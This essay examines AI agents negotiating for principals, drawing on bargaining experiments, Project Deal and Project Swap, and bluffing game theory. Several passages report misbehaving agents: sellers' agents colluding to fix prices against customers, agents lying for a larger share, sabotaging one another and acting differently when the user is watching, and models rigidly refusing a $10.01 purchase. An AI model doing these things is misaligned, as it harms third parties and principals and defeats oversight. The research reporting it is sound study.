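In game theory, a fully rational seller who opens against a fully rational buyer makes an offer that the buyer accepts if demand is high and refuses if it is low. The seller learns from a refusal that demand is low, and the buyer then makes a counteroffer. AI sellers instead opened at an average of 60.5 units, close to the compromise that suits neither kind of buyer. AI buyers who moved first did better, asking for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low.

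The agents undid most of the earlier damage in later rounds. In the core experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. Nearly two thirds of the shortfall came from poor terms in otherwise sensible contracts, about a quarter from failed talks, and the rest from contracts that lost money for one party.

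Weaker models signed almost all of those losing contracts. The weakest tier signed them in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini alone in 36.2%, although every agent had instructions in its prompt to refuse them. The flagship models signed none. A principal who later discovers such a contract has a new dispute to resolve.

The agents also took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. If each extra round reduced the value of the deal at the rates in the prompts, the agents would have lost about a third of the possible profit. In the study, this figure is a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. A round between two language models takes seconds, but the delay would matter if people had to approve each offer.

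Much of the bargaining moved profit from one side to the other. Each prompt stated how much both parties lost by waiting. Buyers took 71% of the profit when the seller was the impatient one, and 40% when the buyer was much more impatient than the seller. The split also varied by the model's developer. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers averaged 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Two firms could therefore get very different terms from the same facts because they had chosen different vendors.

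A principal can easily tell its agent to be patient even if delay would hurt the principal. If both principals do this, their advantages should roughly cancel, as the lawyers' did in the New Jersey arbitrations. Pairs of patient agents took the longest to agree (3.39 rounds) and failed to agree slightly more often than other pairs.

The study shows that capable models can find nearly all of the joint profit in this kind of problem without anyone explaining the strategy to them. The 98.9% agreement rate is not evidence that AI negotiators do better than people, because in laboratory experiments the study cites, people with private information also agreed most of the time and with little delay.

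### Why a better agent need not help both sides

In the supply-chain study, the buyer received 41.9% of the profit when GPT-5-mini acted for both parties, and 52.3% when the stronger GPT-5.2 replaced it on the buyer's side only. Mixed pairs of these models did not earn significantly more joint profit than matched pairs, so the buyer's gain came mostly from the seller.

A more capable AI negotiator can also increase the combined gains and still leave someone worse off. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided up items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. As the models became more capable, joint efficiency rose, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

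Both things can happen at once in the earlier example of the two shopkeepers. Suppose their agents would have split the stock and the customer list evenly, for 50 points each. Party 1 then buys a better agent, which secures all of the stock and two thirds of the customer list, leaving Party 1 with 90 points and Party 2 with 23. The total rises from 100 to 113, so only 13 points of Party 1's 40-point gain come from the better trade. The other 27 come from Party 2. The new deal is a Pareto improvement on an impasse, which would leave each party with 20 points, but not on the even split.

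Measuring exploitation also requires a definition of a fair deal. A Princeton thesis of the same title (2026) describes the standard for the first two games as the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no deal. For the shopkeepers, the 70–70 trade gives each a gain of 50, for a product of 2,500. The 90–23 deal gives gains of 70 and 3, for a product of 210. By this standard, Party 2 loses 47 points compared with the best even trade, rather than the 27 lost compared with the original split. In the game about shared projects, the standard was to divide costs according to how much each party benefits.

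Unequal agents hurt results less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capable models did not always get better results when competition was intense, and that giving models more time to reason did not reliably help them bargain. It measured capability partly by LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on chatbots' answers. This may explain some of the irregularity, since pleasing readers and bargaining well are different skills.

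Other work also warns against judging a model's bargaining skill by its general capability. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found that average profits for one role rose with model size, but two of the largest models it tested, which were similar in size, finished about 1,260 profit units apart. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) concludes that improving general capability alone will not guarantee rational and fair outcomes.

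If the danger comes from a gap in ability between the agents, giving both parties equally good agents should reduce it. PieArena's results fit this, since its best models came close to the maximum joint gain when they faced copies of themselves. But a principal who benefits from the gap has no reason to close it. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) examined which agents people would choose if they could see how each performed against the others. It treated the choice of agent as a game and looked for combinations in which nobody would gain by switching. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, offered the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A simple, rigid strategy exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Principals who expect to face those models might therefore choose a rigid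 agent, even if it is bad at finding trades.

### Does joint gain mean less conflict?

Joint gain should reduce conflict when the parties are fighting over something they could have traded, as the shopkeepers might. An agent that is good at finding trades helps less when only one thing is at issue, as in PieArena's property sale, where GPT-5's skill could only change who got the money.

The way an agent reaches a deal may also affect the next dispute. In PieArena's multi-issue negotiations, models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, although a typical difference in lying was associated with only about two percentage points more. Models with a better reputation for fair dealing tended to get about two points less. A firm might accept a smaller share if it expects to work with the other side for years. But an agent whose instructions mention only the current contract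 has no reason to consider that relationship, and its principal may have to explain the agent's lies later.

People outside the talks can lose as well. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise their own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent told the others that a price war would only cut everyone's margin.

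Even without the channel, the agents kept colluding by watching a public board of listings and matching one another's prices to the penny. The experiment involved Anthropic's own models and had no human sellers for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether people would have colluded less. But nobody had to instruct the agents to collude. They looked for an arrangement that made every seller better off, as a good negotiator does for the parties to a contract dispute.

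The agreement ended a costly rivalry and gave the sellers a large joint gain at their customers' expense. If the wholesale price is $10 and competition would have kept the retail price near that level, a floor of $15 makes every customer who still buys pay about $5 more, and those willing to pay only $12 go without. The joint gain share would still rise, because it counts only the parties to the agreement.

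## Does an AI negotiator soften, pass on or exaggerate its principal's stance?

Whether two agents look for joint gain or fight over the split depends partly on whether each softens, passes on or exaggerates its principal's attitude. Suppose a landlord is withholding a departing tenant's $1,000 deposit because of damage to the flat. In person, an easygoing tenant would open by asking for $600 back, and an angry one for $900. The table shows what might happen if both tenants used agents running on the same model.

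| | Easygoing tenant asks for | Angry tenant asks for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $600 | $900 | $300 |
| Through agents that soften everyone | $500 | $800 | $300 |
| Through agents that even people out | $700 | $750 | $50 |
| Through agents that exaggerate differences | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

If d is what a tenant would have asked for in person, every row fits the same formula:

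agent's demand = a + b × d

Here b is the proportion of the difference between principals that remains when agents negotiate for them. Agents that soften everyone have b = 1 and a = −$100. Agents that reduce differences have b = 1/6, so they make the easygoing tenant more demanding and the angry one less so. Agents that exaggerate differences have b = 5/3. An experiment can therefore find that agents are gentler than people on average without revealing anything about b, and it can find that agents' results vary more than people's without showing that agents are tougher.

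Whether an agent amplifies a conflict should be judged against what the tenant would have done in person, but that isn't always what the tenant wants. The angry tenant might be glad a day later to take $700 and forget the matter. If the agent holds out for $900 over the next three months, it has followed its instructions accurately but served the tenant badly. This is exaggerated loyalty, which means pursuing an instruction further than the principal would want on reflection.

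### From an attitude to an offer

The angry tenant might tell the agent to get the money back and not to let the landlord push it around, but leave out details such as how long the tenant can wait and whether the tenant will need a reference from this landlord. The model also has to interpret the instructions it did get. If it treats the full $1,000 as a limit rather than an opening demand, it will reject an offer of $950. On matters the prompt doesn't cover, such as how fast to concede, the model follows habits from its training, and the landlord's agent responds according to its own habits.

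Those habits seem to lean towards accommodation when nobody has told the model how tough to be. In the trading game where people and language models captured similar shares of the possible gain, the models tended to concede so that others would accept their proposals. This avoided friction, but the models earned less than they could have. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that purpose-built statistical agents in the same game proposed aggressively, were often refused and still earned the most. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found that language-model agents were more intent on agreement than people, which raised the total gain but may have made its division less equal.

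Part of the habit comes from the conversation itself. In the supply-contract experiments, buyers running on GPT-5-mini received 41.9% of the profit when the agents could talk and 51.3% when they could exchange only numbers. The buyer's interests were the same in both cases, so something about the talk favoured the seller. Some of Google's models showed the opposite effect, with results shifting towards sellers when the agents could exchange only numbers. A principal who knows only that an agent will be polite therefore can't predict which side will earn less because of it.

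An AI agent's trained habits can also persist after its principal has described in detail what they want. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude-based agent how he thinks about risk. He then gave it a simulated account with $100,000 to trade shares. The agent kept drifting back to large, stable companies, and Nesler had to push it repeatedly towards the riskier trades he preferred. The newspaper attributes this to models learning from a large amount of conventional financial advice and reproducing its average.

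A landlord who wants an AI negotiator to take a hard line may meet the same resistance, although trading shares is different from bargaining. Softening does not always harm the principal. In its first week, Nesler's agent declined to buy Nvidia shares as their price surged, which avoided an estimated loss of $10,000. Nesler eventually overcame the agent's resistance and got it to trade more or less as he liked.

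### What aggressive instructions did in Project Deal

In Project Deal, an office market in which Claude agents haggled for 69 Anthropic employees, people could choose how their agents negotiated. One wanted colleagues to see him as "nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents could evidently follow such requests. When an employee named Rowan asked for the manner of an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck", his agent tipped its hat and wiped away a tear while shopping for a bicycle.

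Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, including the one whose 186 deals the employees honoured, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees did not know this. Because each person's instructions stayed the same, Anthropic could compare the same employee's results with a strong agent and a weak one. To study the effect of instructions, it had Claude read the interviews and mark which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining.

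| | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) |
| Price received as a seller | about +$1, given the seller's asking and minimum prices (p = 0.275) | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) |
| Price paid as a buyer | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the choice of model had a significant effect on prices, but the aggressive instructions had no significant effect. The median item sold for $12, so a difference of a couple of dollars was substantial. Employees also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

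The finding about instructions is weaker than it first looks, because 69 people who picked their own instructions were too few to rule out a useful effect. The two estimates for the chance of a sale are nearly the same size, and neither is significant. For buyers, the reported figures give a 95% confidence interval that runs from aggressive instructions saving about $3.30 per purchase to adding about $4.50. That range includes savings larger than the one from using Opus.

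The result for sellers is also hard to interpret. Items from aggressive sellers went for roughly $6 more, but these employees had also named prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews, and Anthropic found that almost all of the gap disappeared once it adjusted for those prices. That adjustment is correct if aggressive people owned more valuable things. But a tough seller may express toughness by naming a high price. If so, the adjustment removes the main way that toughness affected the sale, leaving only the effect of telling the agent to be aggressive about a price already chosen. The angry tenant who asks for $900, for example, has expressed most of the anger through that amount, regardless of how the request is worded.

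### Losing without noticing

The employees with weaker agents did not notice they were doing worse. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 and deals by Opus agents at 4.05. Twenty-eight of the people surveyed had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank the resulting bundles of purchases and sales. Seventeen preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku bundle, a split that chance could easily produce.

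Satisfaction scores do not reveal how an unnoticed loss could lead to conflict later. A seller who loses $2.68 without knowing it has no quarrel with the buyer, so the talks end peacefully, but the seller also has no reason to correct or replace the agent. If the same thing happens in a redundancy settlement, a dispute may begin when the employee learns that colleagues with better agents received more.

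The comparison also shows that an agent can keep to the style its principal wants and still be careless about substance. Rowan's agent, still in character as the cowboy, announced publicly that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. Everyone in the market had the same budget, so this revealed little, and the agent paid $65. A buyer with a secret limit would have wanted the agent to be more discreet.

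### Ruthless and cooperative agents in Project Swap

Anthropic's later book exchange, Project Swap, controlled the instructions more closely. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. According to Clubic, a French technology site, 201 people took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to see that everyone went home with a book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

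Agents told to be cooperative accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as those told to be ruthless, so the instruction clearly changed their behavior, though it barely affected their results. Clubic reports that ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* explains that the scale runs from 0 to 1.

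A rare behaviour can double in frequency without changing the average much. If ruthless agents took a worse book in 5% of their trades and cooperative agents in 10%, most trades would be the same under both instructions. In a market with plenty of books, an agent that gives way on one can also find another nearly as good. A tenant and a landlord arguing over a single deposit have no such alternative, so the difference between a ruthless agent and a considerate one might be much larger.

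The score has a further weakness. Anthropic calculated it from Claude's ranking of the books, which agreed with the person's own on only 61% of pairs, so a ruthless agent could have scored well by securing a book its person didn't want. Even so, the 0.02 difference offers some reassurance to principals who worry about losing out if their agent considers others. By Claude's ranking, asking an agent in this market to look after everyone left its principal only slightly worse off.

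### Why other experiments find that the principal matters

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra describe an experiment in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated for them. Notes from a talk on the paper describe the task as bargaining over the sale of cars. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, results varied more between pairs of agents than between pairs of people.

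Imas and colleagues found that principals' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the results, even though the agents had no information about who their principals were. These traits must have affected the results through the instructions people wrote. Sometimes their effect was the reverse of the one seen when people negotiate with each other, so a trait that helps someone negotiate directly may hurt them when they instruct an agent. They also found large differences in what they call machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what one actually wants.

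That last finding complicates the idea that agents exaggerate their principals' attitudes. Suppose the two tenants are equally angry, but one writes a clear prompt and the other a confused one. Their agents might ask for $900 and $600, a $300 gap that reflects no difference in attitude. Greater variation in results could therefore come from exaggerated stances, unequal skill at writing instructions, or both.

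Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with this work. Several differences between the experiments could explain it.

The most obvious difference is who wrote the instructions. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own prompts, whereas Anthropic built each employee's prompt from an interview that Claude conducted. An interviewer that asks everyone for a minimum price will get one even from people who would not have thought to include it. Interviews should therefore reduce differences in fluency, and may also filter out some of the attitude.

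The experiments also differed in what they varied. Imas and colleagues used the same model throughout, so the model could not explain any of the variation they found. Anthropic compared the effect of switching between its leading and smallest models with the effect of changing the tone of instructions from colleagues trading household goods. Its finding that the model matters more than the instructions partly reflects the wide gap between those two models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varied other instructions and got the opposite ranking. Among the factors it changed, the patience figures stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in how the parties divided the profit, and all the others, including the model's capability, accounted for the remaining 10%.

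The content of an instruction probably matters more than its intensity. A minimum price or a figure for the principal's patience changes which offers the agent should accept. An order to be aggressive sets neither, and a model may express it mainly in its choice of words. According to the notes from Imas's talk, prompts that merely set a minimum or maximum price are bad, and prompts with a rich set of instructions are good. A price limit sets the point where the agent should stop, but how it bargains within the zone of agreement is left to the model's habits. In the largest competition of this kind, with 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people, Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on results. Those entrants were competing to design a strategy, which is a much bigger intervention than asking for a hard bargainer at the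 end of a ten-minute chat.

On this reading, an agent passes on numbers and procedures fairly well, reflects its principal's mood mostly in its style, and tends to accommodate the other side where its instructions leave gaps. To test this directly, three similar groups of people could handle the same dispute, one in person, one through agents built from interviews, and one through agents they had prompted themselves, with all agents running on the same model. The difference between the groups' average demands would show how much agents soften their principals' stance, and the relation between each person's measured anger and their agent's demands would give an estimate of b.

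### When loyalty goes too far

An agent can do harm by following an instruction more strictly than its principal intended. MIT Sloan describes an experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo, Aral and Ju in which people and language models had to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake for no more than $10, but the shop charged $10.01. Most people bought the flour, while the models almost always refused because the price exceeded the limit. The researchers could teach models to handle such exceptions by training them on people's explanations of their choices. Without that training, an agent might abandon a $50,000 settlement over a difference too small to matter to its principal.

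An AI negotiator can also fail by taking its principal's side too strongly, and the best evidence about this comes from research on AI advice. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users and approve of their actions more readily than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested how this affects people who are in a conflict with someone else. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some got advice from a sycophantic model and others from one that was not. In one experiment, participants chatted with the model about a real conflict in their own lives.

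Cheng and colleagues found that people who received sycophantic advice were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. These effects appeared across a broad range of participants, not just among vulnerable people or those unfamiliar with the technology. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This may explain why its users were less inclined to make amends, though the experiments did not test that explanation separately.

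As an adviser, the model could influence these participants' thinking, but it never bargained for them or spoke to the other person. The results therefore do not show that AI negotiators push their principals' claims too hard.

An AI could make a dispute harder to settle before the bargaining starts. For example, an angry tenant might initially be willing to accept $700 from a landlord who would pay up to $800. The tenant describes the dispute to a model that is preparing the agent's instructions, and the model agrees that the landlord has behaved disgracefully. By the end of the interview, the tenant will accept nothing under $900, so there is no longer a figure both sides would accept. An agent that then refuses $800 is passing on the tenant's stance accurately. Someone who checked its messages against its instructions would find nothing wrong, even though the tenant is less willing to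 settle than before the interview.

Once the talks begin, sycophancy might instead soften the agent's stance. Most of what the agent now reads comes from the landlord's side, and a model that tends to please whoever it is talking to might concede too much. If sycophancy had also hardened the client's position during the interview, the client would be particularly unhappy with the result, feeling entitled to $900 when the agent had settled for $600. This is speculation, but it would fit both Cheng and colleagues' results and the concessions that models make in bargaining games.

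Users are unlikely to correct this themselves. Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who chose between two negotiating agents based on customer preference might well pick the one that makes disputes harder to settle. Agents can also show exaggerated loyalty in ways that no client has asked for or would consider helpful, as when agents in Anthropic's multi-agent experiments sabotaged one another.

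### Clear mandates and check-ins

Lawyers have long guarded against representatives who misjudge their clients by writing down what the representative may do and requiring them to consult the client before doing anything else. In French law, as Clubic points out, a person who acts for someone else under a mandate can do nothing beyond its terms, a rule dating from the Civil Code of 1804. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the rule does not apply to it directly.

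On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to The Insider's summary, the newspaper's sources said the company was trying to decide how insistent an agent should be, when it should check with its user and how far it should trust other agents. The company has also considered having the user sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

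A better mandate should help most with missing information, which was the main problem in the book market. Principals could state which terms matter, what they would give up to get them, how much delay would hurt them, and whether they expect to deal with the other side again. They could replace "be tough" with something an agent can act on, such as "open at $900, accept $700, and do not threaten legal action without asking me". Realtid reports that the Project Swap researchers suggest agents may need certification, much as American brokers need a licence, and a test that the agent has understood its client. For instance, an agent could show the tenant five possible settlements, ranked by what it thinks the tenant would prefer, and start bargaining only once the tenant has corrected the ranking.

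Even a careful mandate can't cover everything. One Project Deal agent bought its employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Few people would think to list their possessions before sending an agent shopping, but anyone would spot the mistake if asked to approve the purchase. The employees weren't asked to approve deals, an arrangement Anthropic says it would not recommend outside an experiment. Approving every final deal need not have been a burden, since the 186 deals, with two sides each, would have required between five and six answers per person on average.

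Approval of every offer would be another matter. It is worth asking the principal when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the interruption:

probability of guessing wrong × loss if wrong > cost of asking

An agent that picks the preferred book 61% of the time is wrong 39% of the time. If the wrong book is worth $5 less to the reader, guessing loses $1.95 on average, and many people would pay that much to avoid being asked. But when the agent is choosing between two settlements that differ by $500 in value to a tenant, guessing with the same accuracy loses $195 on average, so the agent should ask.

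People may want to keep more control than is good for their results. Zhu and colleagues compared an adviser that proposed moves for the person to approve, a coach that criticised the person's own proposals, and a delegate that acted alone once the person had handed over a turn. Participants preferred the adviser but earned the most on average with the delegate. Only points were at stake in the game, which used coloured chips, whereas a tenant might reasonably accept a slightly worse settlement to decide for themselves whether to accuse the landlord of lying.

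Check-ins would do little to protect people whose agents run on weaker models. In Project Deal, people rated the deals from weak and strong models as equally fair, so they would presumably have approved most of the worse deals if asked. To recognize a worse deal, they would need outside information, such as recent sale prices for similar items.

How the agent words its request for approval also matters. It might write that the landlord has offered $700, says the repairs cost $300 and has sent receipts. Or it might write that the landlord still refuses to return $300 of the tenant's money. Both could be true, but a tenant who reads only the second message is likely to refuse. If sycophantic models tend to leave out the other person's side, each check-in could restart the quarrel, with the principal approving every refusal. Requiring each request to state the other side's position and reasons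 would be an easy way to address this, but nobody should assume it works before testing it.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that an agent negotiates differently when its user is present. A principal who watches the agent and approves of its conduct therefore can't assume that it bargains the same way when left alone.

A signed mandate can reassure a landlord who doubts whether a deal will hold, because it proves that the agent has authority to settle. But if it also shows that the agent may settle for $700, the landlord could use that figure to bargain against the agent. The mandate would have to let the other side verify the agent's authority while keeping the limit private. Tests such as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which evaluates personal agents on privacy and consent when they bargain under pressure from institutions, are a first step towards finding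 out whether agents can do this.

A signature also gives the agent authority to act on a limit that the principal may have set in a passing mood. If the tenant signs while furious, the mandate will record a limit of $900 and the agent will have authority to refuse $800. A human lawyer might suggest sleeping on it. An agent could do the same by asking the tenant to confirm the limit the next morning, before it sends the landlord anything.

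## When does holding firm end in no deal?

A principal may set too strict a limit out of anger or on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up the ability to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer can't prove that $16,000 is the limit just by saying so, but could make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Paying more than $16,000 would then cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth. A seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

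An agent can commit the buyer just as the bet does. If the buyer sends someone with instructions to pay no more than $16,000 and no power to change them, the seller gains nothing by arguing. Schelling's point holds only if the seller knows about the instructions, believes they are final, and is still free to give way. If the seller has already sent an agent who can't go below $18,000, both sides lose a sale they wanted.

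AI negotiators make it easy for both sides to commit to incompatible limits by accident. Principals usually write the instructions before the talks start, and the other side can't read them, so each party can bind itself without knowing that the other has too. An AI negotiator can announce that its limit is final, but a bluffing one can say the same, so the other side may not believe it. The commitment may then cause a deadlock without having given the principal any leverage.

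### A false limit in the instructions

Suppose a used camera is worth $100 to a buyer and $60 to its seller. Each tells an agent a limit, and the agents set the price halfway between the two. If the buyer and seller both tell the truth, the price is $80 and each gains $20. If only the buyer bluffs, claiming a limit of $75, the price falls to $67.50, so the buyer gains $32.50 and the seller $7.50. The seller can gain the same advantage over a truthful buyer by claiming a limit of $85. If both bluff, the buyer's stated limit is below the seller's, and the agents report that no deal is possible.

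| | Seller states $60 (true) | Seller states $85 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer states $100 (true) | Buyer $20, seller $20 | Buyer $7.50, seller $32.50 |
| Buyer states $75 (false) | Buyer $32.50, seller $7.50 | No deal |

Each party does best to bluff if the other is honest and to be honest if the other bluffs, which makes this a game of Chicken. A buyer who could bluff first, and prove it, would have the advantage Schelling described. The seller would then do best to state $60 and accept the $7.50, and none of the $40 would be lost.

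When both write their instructions at the same time, neither knows what the other has done. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each bluffs just often enough that the other does equally well by bluffing or by being honest. If the seller bluffs with probability p, the buyer can expect:

gain from honesty = 20(1 − p) + 7.5p = 20 − 12.5p

gain from bluffing = 32.5(1 − p) = 32.5 − 32.5p

The two are equal when p = 12.5/20 = 0.625, and the same calculation holds for the seller. Both therefore bluff in 39% of cases (0.625 × 0.625), and the camera then goes unsold. The expected joint gain falls from $40 to about $24.40, or $12.20 each, so both would have done better if both had stated their limits honestly.

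The 62.5% threshold might also apply to a market with many buyers and sellers. As long as fewer than 62.5% of sellers bluff, a buyer earns more by bluffing, so bluffing should spread. If agents in a market rarely deadlock today, that may be only because few principals have tried bluffing yet.

Modest bluffs don't prevent a deal. If the buyer states $85 and the seller $75, each has exaggerated by $15 and the price is still $80. The deal fails only when the two exaggerations add up to more than the width of the zone of agreement, here $40. Deals are therefore easiest to lose when the zone is narrow. If the camera were worth only $70 to the buyer, exaggerations totalling more than $10 would prevent the sale.

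Both agents in this example follow their instructions, add no lies of their own and split the apparent gain evenly. Two people haggling face to face might open with the same bluffs, but a buyer who heard $85 could raise the offer on the spot. If the principals would have backed down in this way, delegation made otherwise harmless bluffs binding and cost them about $15.60 on average.

### Letting the agent go back to its principal

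The obvious fix is to let agents report a deadlock and ask for new instructions. Suppose both principals bluff at first but then state their true limits, and the extra round costs each of them $2 in time and effort. They now agree on a sale at $80, and each gains $18 after that cost.

Because a deadlock is no longer so bad, everybody bluffs. A buyer who faces a bluffing seller gets $7.50 by being honest and $18 by bluffing. But the joint gain is still $36, much better than $24.40.

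Permission to go back raises the joint gain only if going back costs each side less than about $7.80. At $10 each, everybody still bluffs (a gain of $10 beats $7.50), and the joint gain is $20. At $15 each, a failed round leaves the parties with $5 apiece, and the earlier calculation gives a bluffing probability of 83% and a joint gain of about $19. Both joint gains are lower than when the agents couldn't go back at all. A message to a principal's phone might well be cheap enough, but a second vote by a company's board probably would not.

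A party may prefer an agent that can't go back after a deadlock, even when going back costs little. Suppose only the buyer's agent has permission to go back, and the seller knows this. The seller can safely state $85, because the buyer will have to give way after a deadlock. The buyer saves $2 by stating $100 at the start, and the seller takes most of the gain.

| | Seller's agent can go back | Seller's agent can't |
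|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent can go back | $18 each | Buyer $7.50, seller $32.50 |
| Buyer's agent can't | Buyer $32.50, seller $7.50 | $12.20 each, on average |

Each party gains by withdrawing its agent's permission, whatever the other side does, so both end up with $12.20 instead of $18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one litigators' clients face. This result assumes that a principal who goes back reveals the whole truth. A shrewder buyer would go back and accept exactly $85, gaining $13 after the cost of the extra round, slightly more than $12.20. One side would then do better to keep the permission if the other had withdrawn it. A trading platform could remove the temptation by giving every agent a right to consult that no one can waive.

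### Ruthless agents in the MIT competition

Language models can break off talks because of how the other side behaves, even when the two sides' limits leave room for a deal. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the MIT competition that Vaccaro and colleagues held in February 2025.

Each entrant wrote one prompt for all the negotiations. Entrants practised on the sale of a lamp, tested their agents on the sale of a table, which they had not prepared for, and then revised their prompts. In the final, the agents negotiated with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers told every agent that it could walk away. They judged the agents on the value they claimed, the joint value they created, the impression they left on the other side and the number of turns they took. Every agent ran on the same small, outdated model, so their differences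 came from the prompts.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Across all the rental and job negotiations, warm agents earned more points for themselves and created more joint value than cold agents. Among only the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less for themselves than cold agents and did not create significantly more joint value. Their overall advantage came from reaching deals more often.

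A cold agent can take more per deal than a warm one and still gain less overall. In a hypothetical example, a cold agent that takes 60% of the available gain but reaches a deal only 70% of the time averages 42%, while a warm agent that takes 48% and reaches a deal 95% of the time averages about 46%. Comparing only completed deals may also make warm agents look softer than they are. If cold agents reach agreement mostly with easy opponents, their completed deals will look good partly because their failed negotiations with difficult opponents aren't counted.

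The study's revised 2025 version keeps this finding, and the published version of June 2026 seems to as well, at least in outline. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents could sometimes get strong terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to reach an impasse.

One entrant called an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so many impasses that it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and creating it. Its counterparts also liked dealing with it, so an agent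 can evidently be firm about terms without being unpleasant.

In the camera sale, bluffing would stop being profitable if honest agents walked away from bluffers more than 38% of the time, because a bluffer would then expect less than $20 even in a market where everybody else was honest. But an agent that walks away loses its own principal $7.50, and a principal with one camera to sell would rather have the money than help discourage buyers in general from bluffing.

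Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. If so, toughness would be least likely to cause an impasse when the party facing it has the most to lose from one. The competition also consisted of single encounters, so no agent could punish an opponent for how it behaved in an earlier negotiation.

### How rigid are AI negotiators?

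*LLM Rationalis?* tries to measure rigidity directly. It compares people with four small OpenAI models, each of which bargained 100 times against a copy of itself. They negotiated over a house, with limits of $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer. For each side, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the sequence of offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

In this formula, d is the middle of the negotiator's range, b is half the distance it moves, c sets when it moves and a sets how quickly. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds. For talks that last T rounds, the concession-rigidity index is:

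index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

Negotiators score close to 1 if they hardly move for most of the talks and then concede in one short burst, and close to 0 if they concede at an even pace. Human sellers, for example, scored 0.72 in talks averaging 5.6 rounds, which means they made most of their concessions within about a round and a half.

| Negotiators | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
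|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

The researchers conclude that the models were too rigid in some roles and too compliant in others. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid than people. They inferred from GPT-4.1-mini's score as a buyer that it complied too readily.

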